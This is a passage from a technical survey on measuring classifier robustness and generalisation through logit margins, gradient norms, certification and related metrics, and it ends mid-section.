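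The worst case is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to change the prediction. A very small alteration of length r can move an output by at most about r times its gradient norm, and a step of that length along the gradient moves it by about that much. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, therefore measure robustness by the average squared gradient norm. They describe it as a first-order approximation of the adversarial risk, which is the expected loss when every input is changed in the most harmful way within a set distance.

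The same gradient norm can lead to very different conclusions about random noise and worst-case changes. Suppose a photograph has a logit margin of 1 whose gradient has norm 4, so that the decision boundary is 0.25 away if the slope stays constant. Because almost all random noise is perpendicular to the gradient, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate would flip the prediction only in a 25-standard-deviation event. An input whose prediction stays the same across thousands of noisy copies may therefore still be very close to the boundary.

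*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that training only for average performance gives accurate but brittle networks, while training for the worst case is overly conservative. It proposes a middle course called probabilistic robustness, which requires a prediction to survive most changes within a given distance of the input instead of all of them.

A worst-case figure also depends on how one measures the size of the change to the input. One can limit the largest change to any pixel, the length of the whole change, or the sum of the changes to all pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers. On average, their robustness was 23.5 percentage points lower under the most damaging of several distance measures than under the limit on the largest change to any pixel.

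For natural changes, distance (the length of the change in pixel values at the network's input) is a poor guide to the effect on the prediction. The table gives results for some of the mild changes that Kalita and Singh applied to their images, averaged over four convolutional networks.

| Change | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Predictions flipped | Distance, OCTMNIST | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
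| 10% brighter | 19.1 | 2.8% | 8.3 | 3.7% |
| JPEG recompression | 9.3 | 21.7% | 0.6 | 2.3% |
| Slight blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 6.1 | 14.9% |
| Faint noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 2.6 | 21.9% |

On CIFAR-10, recompression changed the images half as much as brightening did but flipped nearly eight times as many predictions. The full Jacobian can predict the effect of a small change in a known direction, but its norm combines all directions into one number.

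Unlike independent noise, natural changes to the input can also push every prediction the same way. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added irrelevant text to the input of models that answer questions about images. The new margin in favour of "yes" was roughly a × (old margin) + b, so the decision boundary, measured on the old margin, moved from 0 to −b/a. If a = 0.8 and b = −0.4, for illustration, the boundary moves to 0.5. A margin of 0.3 then becomes −0.16, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no", and a margin of −0.3 becomes −0.64. Across models and test sets, the flips were concentrated among predictions with small margins.

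When the likely changes to an input are known, testing them is more reliable than predicting their effect from confidence. Cenacchi and colleagues removed groups of fields from each tabular input, starting with the group that lowered the margin most, and recorded how soon the prediction flipped and how fast the margin fell. Using these measurements to choose 20% of cases for review caught 88.9% of the brittle confident predictions, while using confidence or energy scores to choose the same share caught about a third. The comparison somewhat favours these measurements, because the study defined brittleness as flipping under masking, dropout and noise, which resemble removing fields.

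### What a flip implies about the logit margin

Kalita and Singh's rule that a flip requires a logit margin of at most √2 times the length of the logit change holds for any classifier and any kind of change. Let γ be the logit margin, a the predicted class, b a class that overtakes it, and Δ the list of changes in the logits. The proof has four steps:

1. Before the change, class a leads class b by at least γ, because γ is its lead over the runner-up.
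2. After the change, b's logit is at least as large as a's. Class b has therefore gained at least γ on class a, so γ ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a ≤ |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|.
3. For any two numbers, (|Δ_a| + |Δ_b|)² ≤ 2(Δ_a² + Δ_b²), because the right side minus the left side is (|Δ_a| − |Δ_b|)², which can't be negative.
4. The squared length ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squares over all classes, so it is at least Δ_a² + Δ_b². Taking square roots gives γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

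The cat photograph has logits of 2 (cat), 1 (dog) and 0, so its margin is 1 and changing the predicted class takes a logit change of length at least 1/√2, or about 0.71. Lowering the cat logit by 0.5 and raising the dog logit by 0.5 is a change of exactly that length and produces a tie, so the √2 in the bound can't be replaced by a smaller constant.

A large change in the logits doesn't always change the predicted class. For example, adding 5 to all three logits is a change of length 8.7, but it leaves every probability the same. Subtracting the average change from each entry of Δ removes this shared part. The proof still holds because step 2 uses only the difference between two entries, and the shortened Δ gives a tighter limit.

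The inequality becomes a worst-case guarantee if one knows how fast the logits can change. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the network, meaning that the logits never change by more than L per unit of input distance. An input change of length ε then moves the logits by at most Lε, and the prediction can't flip if γ is greater than √2 Lε. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits Tsuzuku and colleagues with a closely related result in which the safe distance is the margin divided by L. Computing L exactly is intractable for deep networks, and bounds that are easy to compute tend to be so large that the safe distance is tiny.

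### A certificate that needs only the margin

Kalita and Singh avoid the Lipschitz constant by measuring logit changes on other images. Measuring them on the image in question would be pointless, since running the network on its altered copies already shows whether the label flips. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Take a set of unlabelled calibration images. Make the six mild changes to each one, find the longest of the six logit changes, and multiply its length by √2. Call the result R.
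2. Choose a tolerance β. With n calibration images, sort the values of R and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up, as the threshold. For 1,000 images and a tolerance of 5%, it is the 951st smallest.
3. For each new image, run the network once and certify the prediction if its logit margin exceeds the threshold.

If one of the six changes flips the prediction for a certified image, the flip inequality implies that the image's R is at least its margin, and therefore above the threshold. Suppose the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that all orderings of the 1,001 images are equally likely. Its R is then equally likely to take any rank among them, so it exceeds the 951st smallest calibration value with a probability of at most 50/1,001, just under 5%.

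The rule kept its guarantee in all 84 runs, which covered convolutional networks and transformers on the four image datasets.

| Tolerance | Images certified | Certified but flipped, as a share of all images | Accuracy on certified images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | Below 0.01% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

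The guarantee limits the share of all images that are both certified and unstable, which is weaker than limiting the share of certified images that are unstable. With a tolerance of 5% and 23.2% of images certified, more than a fifth of the certified predictions could flip without violating the guarantee, though only about one in a thousand did. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the rule certified only 1.2% of images at this tolerance, so the guarantee would have held even if all of them had flipped.

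The share of images the rule certified varied widely. At the same tolerance, it was 63.5% on STL-10 for transformers, whose margins were large compared with their logit changes. The rule is conservative because it treats every logit change as pointing in the most harmful direction, and most don't.

Exchangeability fails under distribution shift. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a threshold set on clean images certified between 0.02% and 0.8% of predictions. None of the certified predictions flipped, but there were so few that this is only weak evidence that the threshold stays reliable under shift.

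The certificate also covers only the six changes used to calibrate it. When Kalita and Singh attacked the CIFAR-10 networks by altering each pixel by at most 2/255, the six-change score separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for top-class probability. An attacker who took the score into account could evade it, but would then flip far fewer predictions.

### A worst-case guarantee from random noise

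Randomised smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee by changing the classifier. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the class that wins the most votes. A small change to the image only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote can change only a little.

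If the top two classes have vote shares p₁ and p₂ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the winner stays the same for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and vote shares of 95% and 5%, this gives 0.125 × (1.645 + 1.645) = 0.41. In practice p₁ comes from a sample, so one uses a lower limit for it. If all of 100 noisy copies agree, the 95% lower limit is about 97%, and the guaranteed distance is 0.47.

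The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network, which may predict a different class. The vote also ignores confidence, because a copy classified with probability 0.51 counts as much as one classified with 0.99. Kumar and colleagues therefore average the probabilities, or the probability margins, over the noisy copies and compute the distance within which that average stays above a chosen level.

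### When the logit margin tracks the distance to the boundary

Finding an image's input-space margin usually means searching for the nearest image with a different predicted class, which takes too much computation for a system that must respond immediately. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, asked whether the logit margin could be used instead. They call a network margin-consistent if the two margins rank images in the same order.

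A logit-margin threshold can perfectly separate fragile from robust images at every radius if and only if the network is margin-consistent, meaning that images farther from the decision boundary have larger logit margins. To see why consistency is necessary, suppose image A is farther from the boundary than image B but has a smaller logit margin. At a radius between the two distances, B is fragile and A is robust, but any threshold that flags B also flags A.

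They tested 32 networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. All had undergone adversarial training, in which the training images are altered to make the network's loss as large as possible. They measured consistency with the Kendall rank correlation, the share of image pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They counted an image as fragile if changing each pixel by at most 8/255 could flip the prediction.

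| Network | Rank correlation | AUROC for spotting fragile images | Robust images flagged when catching 95% of fragile ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.28 | 0.675 | 83% |
| Second weakest | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83% |
| Third weakest | 0.68 | 0.930 | 30% |
| Strongest | 0.85 | 0.980 | 12% |

A correlation of 0.28 means that the rankings agreed on 64% of pairs, and 0.85 means about 92%. The logit margin was therefore a good substitute in 30 of the 32 networks. For those networks, attacking 500 images was enough to choose a margin threshold, which could then be used to estimate how many of the 10,000 test images the network would still classify correctly under attack.

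A Lipschitz constant doesn't ensure consistency, because it sets only an upper bound on the logit margin. If the margin changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, an image 0.1 from the boundary can have any margin up to 1, and an image 0.5 away can have any margin up to 5. The closer image could therefore have a margin of 0.9 and the farther one a margin of 0.2, which would rank them in the wrong order. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency appears when the layers before the final one preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. Their measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it.

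Robust accuracy did not reliably predict consistency. The second least consistent network kept 63.9% accuracy under attack, more than most of the others. The two least consistent networks were both trained with methods that directly enlarge the distance to the boundary, but two networks are too few to show that this was the cause. For each of them, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network on 5,000 images to predict distance from the hidden features. This raised the AUROC from 0.675 to 0.885 for the least consistent network and from 0.833 to 0.937 for the other, so the features contained information about distance that the logit margin did not.

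They also warn that training far beyond the point of zero training errors may weaken consistency, because each class's features then gather around a single point. In ordinary networks, an attack at this radius flips nearly every prediction, so there are few robust images to separate from fragile ones.

Later work seems to have applied the idea without testing it as broadly. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) uses it for classifiers of lung-tissue slides and repeats that the distance to the boundary gives little information about networks without adversarial training. *TriScore* (2026) points out that two inputs with the same margin can differ in how easily their predictions flip, so it combines the margin with the margin's gradient at a late layer.

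Even in ordinary networks, the logit margin is a moderate guide to whether a prediction survives natural changes to the input. In Kalita and Singh's tests, its rank correlation with label stability ranged from 0.40 to 0.68 and averaged 0.55.

### Why a small gradient does not prove stability

Suppose a classifier has a single input x and a logit margin of

4 − 100 × max(0, x − 0.1)

which a ReLU network with one hidden unit can produce. At x = 0 the margin is 4 and its gradient is zero, so the first-order distance to the boundary is infinite. But the margin starts to fall at x = 0.1 and reaches zero at x = 0.14, where the prediction flips. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would practically never reveal this, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would flip about 8% of copies.

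The gradient gives the slope only at a single point, so a guarantee needs a limit on the slope across the whole distance it covers. Du and Ma include this condition explicitly when they state the standard result. If the margin over every rival changes by at most L per unit of distance everywhere within a radius R, the prediction cannot change within a distance of R or margin/L, whichever is smaller. In the example, the slope is zero everywhere within 0.1 of the starting point, so the guaranteed distance is 0.1. A radius of 0.2 includes the steep part, so L becomes 100 and the guaranteed distance falls to 0.04. Both guarantees are correct but shorter than the true distance of 0.14.

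A large gradient doesn't prove that a prediction is fragile. If the margin started at 4, fell at 100 per unit for a distance of 0.01 and then stayed at 3, the first-order estimate of the distance to a flip would be 0.04, but the prediction would never flip.

Du and Ma tested how well the first-order distance predicts flips in a text-generation system that produces vectors and uses a decoder network to turn them into tokens. They perturbed the vectors, either in random directions or along the gradient towards the strongest rival token, and checked whether the chosen token changed.

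For disturbances along the gradient, dividing the margin by its gradient norm predicted flips better than the raw margin in all nine comparisons that had both flips and non-flips, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 1.00 for the ratio and 0.42 to 0.86 for the raw margin. Much of this advantage came from accounting for the size of the disturbance, which was done only for the ratio. When Du and Ma also accounted for size when using the margin, the ratio's advantage shrank to between 0.004 and 0.075, and four of the nine intervals included zero. For random directions, the ratio had no consistent advantage.

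The ratio also failed as a safe radius. Of 198 disturbances along the gradient that were shorter than the estimated distance, 27 changed the token. The tests overlapped too much to treat this 14% as a general failure rate, but even one such change shows that the ratio does not guarantee a stable prediction. Curvature is one possible reason. Another is that the score considers only the top two rivals, so a token outside them could overtake first.

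Comparing two networks by gradient norm can rank their robustness in the wrong order. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) averaged the input-gradient norm for each example and found that adversarial training shifted the distribution towards higher values. Yet adversarially trained networks withstand small input changes better than ordinarily trained ones. Saturation probably explains part of this, because ordinary training produces more confident predictions.

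### Gradient masking

Many attacks follow the gradient to find a change that flips the prediction. If the gradient is zero, wrong or very noisy, the attack fails and the network looks robust when it isn't. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in trained image classifiers that gave one class all the probability, and traced them to rounding in floating-point arithmetic.

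Masking can also come from a step outside the network. Suppose a system first rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels. Tiny changes to the input usually don't change the rounded values, so the derivative of this step is zero almost everywhere, and so is the input gradient of the whole system. But a change large enough to move pixels to another level still reaches the network. An input-gradient norm of zero, though correctly calculated, is therefore not evidence that this system's predictions are stable.

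*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) checks for three warning signs, and *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) adds a test with a second network. Masking is likely if:

- Attacks stop succeeding more often as the allowed distance grows. With no limit on distance, one could replace the image with a picture of another class, so every attack should eventually succeed.
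- One large step along the gradient flips more predictions than many small steps. Many steps should do at least as well, since each one can correct the direction.
- The apparent robustness depends on randomness in the gradients.
- Changes computed on a different network flip more predictions than changes computed on the network itself. An attack with accurate gradients should do better on the network it was designed for.

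A simple way to check a gradient norm is to compare the change in the logit margin that the gradient predicts with the actual change at the distance of interest. In the one-input example, the gradient predicts no change between x = 0 and x = 0.2, but the margin falls by 10.

### Training with a penalty on the gradient

Penalising large input gradients during training could make a network less sensitive to small changes in the input. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed such a penalty in the early 1990s. Their method adds to the usual loss a multiple of the squared norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. They called it double backpropagation because each training step computes a gradient and then differentiates through that calculation. They wanted to improve accuracy on new data, and the literature on adversarial examples in deep networks began about two decades later.

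Later work found that such penalties also improve robustness. Hoffman and colleagues, who used random projections to estimate the logit Jacobian with little computation, reported better resistance to random noise and attacks, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) reached 52% accuracy under attack on ImageNet with a gradient penalty, which used about 60% of the computation of adversarial training. Adversarial training reached 56%.

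That result depended on smooth activation functions. In a ReLU network, the logits are linear within each region, and a penalty on their slope at the training images does not depend on where the next region begins. In the one-input example, the gradient at x = 0 is already zero, so a penalty there would not move the steep part farther away.

Training can reduce a penalty on the loss gradient partly by making the network more confident, because larger weights can shrink the loss gradient of a correct prediction without moving the boundary, as in the linear example with two inputs. Larger weights do not reduce a penalty on the logit gradient, but shrinking all the logits would, again without moving the boundary. Since training directly lowers the penalised norm, a low value afterwards is weak evidence of robustness, and the network needs a separate test with attacks.

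Computation is the main practical obstacle. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that penalising the input Jacobian takes substantial computation, and recommends relying instead on a side effect of ordinary training that also limits curvature. The paper aims to stabilise explanations of predictions, such as heatmaps, rather than the predictions themselves.

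*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients* describes a method that estimates the few directions in which the network is most sensitive and trains against them, without differentiating with respect to the input. On inputs with 784 coordinates, seven such directions accounted for about two thirds of the effect of adversarial changes, while seven random directions accounted for almost none. Training took about as much computation as 2.8 attack steps per epoch, which is 8.7 times less than adversarial training with 40 steps. But adversarial training with many steps produced substantially more robust networks when large changes were allowed.

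*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) trains classifiers for both quantities in the ratio of margin to sensitivity. It rewards a large logit margin and penalises the difference between the predicted distributions for an image and an altered copy. The penalty measures sensitivity over a finite distance, whereas the input gradient measures it at a single point. However, the penalty covers only the kinds of alteration used in training.

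Pushing the gradient norm down can also make a network less accurate. Dohmatob and Bietti studied networks with one hidden layer that learn a quadratic function from unlimited data. When the hidden layer has too few units to represent the function, the trained network's relative squared gradient norm (its average squared gradient norm divided by the true function's) and its relative test error (its test error divided by the error from always predicting zero) add up to 1. For example, a network with 80% of the true function's average squared gradient norm has a relative test error of 20%. The network is more stable than the true function because it has failed to learn part of it.

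## Comparing trained networks by their average margin, entropy and gradient norm

People also use margin, entropy and gradient norm to compare whole networks, such as two finished classifiers or the checkpoints (saved copies) of one training run. They usually want to know which network is more decisive, which is more stable, or which will be more accurate on new data. Researchers call performance on new data generalisation, and often measure it by the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Anyone with enough labelled test data can measure the gap directly, so the three measures are more useful when labels are scarce, or for explaining why one network generalises better than another.

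### Sensitivity and the generalisation gap

Large networks can classify every training image correctly and still differ a lot in accuracy on new images. To test whether sensitivity is related to this difference, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. They chose the settings at random, with 2 to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer. They kept only the networks that classified all or nearly all of their training images correctly, 2,160 on CIFAR-10 and 2,097 on CIFAR-100. A smaller experiment covered handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Because training accuracy was practically 100%, the gap between training and test accuracy was practically the same as the test error.

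On all four datasets, networks with a lower average norm of the probability Jacobian on test images tended to have a smaller generalisation gap. Training loss was a much worse predictor of generalisation. On CIFAR-10, the network that generalised best had a training loss many orders of magnitude higher than some networks that generalised worse. The loss on a correctly classified image falls as its margin grows, so very large margins on the training images did not indicate better accuracy on new ones.

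Novak and colleagues also trained pairs of networks that shared every setting but one:

| Setting changed | Smaller gap and lower Jacobian norm |
|---|---|
| Training labels | True labels, compared with random ones |
| Data augmentation (randomly shifted and flipped training images) | With augmentation |
| Activation function | ReLU, compared with a function whose output has an upper limit |
| Examples per training step | Small batches, compared with the full training set |

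The augmented networks rarely classified every original training image correctly, so this comparison did not require perfect training accuracy. Novak and colleagues checked that augmentation raised test accuracy in every case, so the gap did not shrink merely because training accuracy fell.

The average depends on which inputs are used. One digit classifier's input-gradient norm dropped near training images but stayed about the same along random closed paths far from the data. An average over random noise would therefore describe a part of the function that has little to do with test accuracy.

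These results are correlations. Switching from random to true labels changes a network in many ways, so lower sensitivity could be a by-product of whatever improves accuracy. The norm of the probability Jacobian is also largest for undecided predictions, which are often wrong, so its average may partly reflect how many predictions are undecided. Novak and colleagues did not test whether average entropy would have predicted the generalization gap just as well.

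### Measuring before or after softmax

Novak and colleagues (2018) found that the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well than the probability Jacobian. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, reported that the logit Jacobian was the better predictor for four convolutional network designs trained on CIFAR-10. They also compared the Jacobian norm with their own measure, which is how much the output varies when random noise is added to the input.

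| Measure | Correlation with test loss | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm, probabilities | 0.116 | 1.17 s |
| Jacobian norm, logits | 0.414 | 1.17 s |
| Response to noise, probabilities | 0.381 | 0.09 s |
| Response to noise, logits | 0.648 | 0.09 s |

Forouzesh and colleagues attribute the difference to confident errors, which have a small probability gradient because of saturation and so make a poor network look good. That explanation is sound, but they also predicted test loss, which depends on the logit scale, whereas Novak and colleagues predicted a gap in accuracy. As Forouzesh and colleagues point out, dividing all the logits by a constant leaves accuracy unchanged but divides the loss by roughly that constant and their sensitivity measure by its square. Networks with large logits will therefore tend to have high loss and high measured sensitivity, whatever their accuracy.

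The formula for their measure strengthens this suspicion. It takes the variance of the change in the average logit, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. The average logit therefore can't affect a prediction, so its link to test loss must be indirect, probably through the overall size of the logits.

### Geometric complexity

Dherin and colleagues measured geometric complexity, the average squared norm of the logit Jacobian, on training images. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy, although every network reached zero training loss. When they increased network width, test loss fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent, and geometric complexity followed a similar curve.

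Their most direct evidence comes from adding geometric complexity to the training loss as a penalty. The penalty lowered geometric complexity and raised test accuracy for both a small digit classifier and the ResNet-18. This intervention is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation across networks, but the penalty also changes the logit scale and the course of training.

Novak and colleagues found that networks were more sensitive when trained on random labels than on true ones, but Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity fell as they made more of the training labels wrong. A likely reason for the difference is that Novak and colleagues kept only networks that had memorised every random label, which requires a function that changes sharply between neighbouring images. A network that has not memorised the wrong labels does best by making less confident predictions,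 which keeps its logits small. Low geometric complexity can therefore result from wrong labels as well as from good training.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested whether such measures help someone choose a network. They trained three designs of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many settings and grouped the resulting networks into 26 sets. They used each measure to pick one network from each set, without access to the corrupted and perturbed test images, aiming for the smallest gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on the altered test images. The regret in the table is 0 if the measure always picked out the best network in the set and 1 if it always picked out the worst.

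| Rule for choosing | Average regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 |
| Highest accuracy on ordinary validation images | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| Lowest training loss | 0.195 | 0.122 to 0.275 |
| Lowest calibration error on training images | 0.206 | 0.138 to 0.283 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |

The input-gradient norm did about as well as validation accuracy, and the intervals overlap too much to say it did better. That is a good result for a measure that needs no held-out images. However, the comparison included only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a limit that Nakai and colleagues did not fix in advance. In one design, many of the measures they studied ranked networks no better than chance when the networks differed only in learning rate, but did better when the networks differed in weight decay, a penalty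 on large weights.

### Why generalisation bounds divide the margin

A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on test error in terms of quantities measured on the training data. Margin-based bounds start from the share of training examples whose true-class logit margin is at most some value γ. Researchers divide a measure of the network's sensitivity or size by the margin so that the logit scale cancels. If the bound used the margin alone, it would improve whenever the logit scale grew, even if no prediction changed.

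Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, use geometric complexity for this purpose. For m training examples and k classes, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + 36√(kπ) × C/(γm) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

where C = a₂ + √(a₁ρ/δ). Here a₁ is an upper limit on the geometric complexity over the whole data distribution, and a₂ is an upper limit on the length of the average logit vector. The constant ρ comes from the Poincaré inequality, an assumption about the data. It says that the variance of any function over the data is at most ρ times its average squared gradient, so a function with small gradients can't vary much. Multiplying the logits by 10 multiplies a₁ by 100, and C and γ each by 10, which leaves C/γ unchanged.

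The bound can't hold for every network as stated, though. Suppose the labels are random, and a network gives the right label with a margin of 1 in a tiny neighbourhood of each training image, while all its logits are equal everywhere else. With three or more input coordinates, shrinking the neighbourhoods brings the average squared gradient arbitrarily close to zero. The spline models of Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, which vary only near their training points, behave similarly. With enough training images, the bound would then imply a test error near zero on labels that nobody can predict. The problem seems to be a step of the proof that counts the values the functions can take at the training images. It should count the combinations of values across all the images, of which there are vastly more.

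When Munn and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap and the geometric complexity rose together during training, with both true and random labels. Dividing by the margin removed the rise in geometric complexity. Much of the apparent link within each run may therefore have come from the logits growing at the same time as the gap.

An older bound, by Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky, takes a quantity built from the spectral norms of the layers, which limit how much each layer can stretch its input, and divides it by the margin. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) recounts that a large evaluation in 2019 found only a limited correlation between such measures and the generalisation gap. Dividing by the margin removes the effect of the logit scale, but it doesn't guarantee that the result measures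 something that matters for test accuracy.

The first-order distance for a single input uses the same division. *Neural Expansion* (2026) gives a lower limit on how far one can move from a training image in a chosen direction before the predicted class changes. The limit is the logit margin, minus an allowance for curvature, divided by the size of the logits' rate of change in that direction. In a digit classifier, the average distance over many directions rose by more than half between the first and fiftieth passes through the training data, but the distances shrank in the few directions to which the network was most sensitive. A later checkpoint can therefore be more stable on average but less stable in the worst case.

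### The training loss sets the logit scale

Comparing raw averages is especially risky when two networks were trained with different losses. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* trained small predictive coding networks on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, and otherwise identical ones with squared error, which penalises the squared difference between each output and its target. The figures are averages over ten random seeds.

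| Training loss | Accuracy | Length of the logit vector | Logit margin | AUROC for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.5% | 11.52 | 2.69 | 0.842 |
| Squared error | 79.0% | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.836 |

The cross-entropy networks had logits about 15 times as large and logit margins more than five times as large. Yet the two kinds of network were almost equally accurate, and the gap between their top two probabilities separated right from wrong predictions almost equally well. The large difference in average logit margin therefore indicated very little about either accuracy or error detection.

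Cross-entropy keeps pushing the logits apart, whereas squared error has a fixed target for each logit, usually 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and penalizes overshooting it. Suppose a ten-class network hits these targets exactly on every image. Softmax then gives the true class a probability of only 0.23 and each of the others 0.085. The probability margin is 0.15 and the entropy is 2.23 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30. Judged by its average entropy, the network would seem to have learned almost nothing, although it classifies every image correctly.

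The logit scale can also drift within a single run. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing and followed the path norm, which measures the size of the weights along all the routes from input to output. After the network had classified every training image correctly, the path norm fell slowly with one optimiser and kept rising with another. Dividing it by the margin did not remove the difference, although the test errors were similar. They suggest that training under cross-entropy can keep enlarging the logits when there is little left to learn. Input gradients, like the path norm, grow with the logits, so a trend in margin or gradient norm late in training may reflect scale alone.

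### Do the measures reflect one training state?

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, propose that margin, entropy, confidence and gradient norms all reflect a single hidden variable, the training state, which is how well the network's features separate the classes. If they are right, one could use any of these measures to pick the best checkpoint without a validation set.

Wu and Summa's experiments mainly test the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the last layer's weights, computed on a batch of labelled images. Unlike the input-gradient norm, it does not measure how the network responds to changes in the pixels. Over the training of seven ImageNet networks, its correlation with validation accuracy averaged −0.85. Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gradient norm gave an accuracy on average 4.2 percentage points below that of the best checkpoint, or 1.1 points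 below after tuning the method for each network design. The 1.1-point figure is optimistic because the tuning used the validation results. Wu and Summa call their experiments illustrative and say the method is unreliable for ranking networks from different families.

The measures would move together even without a shared training state. Enlarging the last layer's weights makes correct predictions more confident, which shrinks the gradient, raises the margin and lowers the entropy without changing the features. A better test of the proposal would fix the logit scale, for example by calibrating every checkpoint with temperature scaling, and then check whether the measures still agree with one another and with accuracy.

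Wu and Summa found the opposite relation in image generators, where larger gradients went with better pictures. Researchers therefore have to establish the sign of the relation separately for each kind of task.

### What to report

A comparison is much easier to judge if it follows these rules:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs, and convert the gradients to the same input units if the preprocessing differs. State whether the inputs come from the training or the test set.
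2. Report accuracy, and compare networks of similar accuracy where possible. If two networks both have an average margin of 0.9 on right predictions and 0.4 on wrong ones, but one is 95% accurate and the other 80%, their overall averages are 0.875 and 0.80. The difference comes entirely from accuracy.
3. Train each network with several random seeds and give the spread. A difference between two designs means little if two seeds of the same design differ as much.
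4. Give the median and low and high percentiles as well as the mean.
5. Report right and wrong predictions separately. Large margins on right predictions are welcome, but large margins on wrong ones make errors harder to find.
6. Name the training loss, the version of the margin and the output differentiated. Include at least one measure that does not depend on the logit scale, such as the first-order distance to the decision boundary.

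### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. Two ten-class networks, A and B, classify the same 10,000 test images with the same preprocessing. Both were trained with cross-entropy loss. The figures are averages over five seeds, with the range in brackets.

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Mean probability margin | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Mean probability margin, right predictions | 0.96 | 0.86 |
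| Mean probability margin, wrong predictions | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Mean entropy (nats) | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Mean entropy, right predictions | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Mean entropy, wrong predictions | 0.58 | 1.10 |
| Median logit margin | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Median norm of the logit-margin gradient | 12 | 6 |
| Median first-order distance | 0.74 (0.70–0.79) | 0.75 (0.71–0.80) |
| 5th percentile of first-order distance | 0.04 (0.03–0.05) | 0.09 (0.08–0.10) |

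A is more decisive than B by both margin and entropy, including on images it gets wrong. If a clinic accepted every prediction with a probability margin above 0.6, it would probably accept many more of A's errors than B's. A's logit margins and their gradients are both about twice as large as B's, which is what doubling all the logits would produce. Dividing A's logits by 2 would probably remove most of the difference in decisiveness without changing any predictions.

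The typical image is about as far from the boundary in both networks, since the median first-order distances are practically equal and their ranges overlap, although the logit-margin gradient alone would suggest that B is twice as stable. The networks differ in the images closest to the boundary. One image in twenty lies within an estimated 0.04 of it for A and 0.09 for B, and these ranges do not overlap. B's predictions are therefore probably harder to change with very small perturbations, which an attack on a few hundred images could confirm.

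The two networks have the same accuracy, so they generalise equally well to images like those in the test set. The results of Nakai and colleagues are weak evidence that the less sensitive network will do better on corrupted images. Labelling a few hundred such images and counting each network's errors would be a far more reliable test.

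## Checking what the network relies on

Suppose a hospital scans every patient with suspected retinal disease on one scanner that leaves a faint mark on its images. A classifier that recognises the disease and one that recognises the mark could give the same outputs on every test scan. Their accuracy, margins and entropies would match, but only the first would still work after the hospital replaced the scanner.

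### Identical outputs on the test data

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, proved a theorem about such pairs. It covers every measure that depends only on the test inputs, their labels and the model's outputs, including accuracy, calibration error, margin and entropy. The proof constructs two models that agree on all of these:

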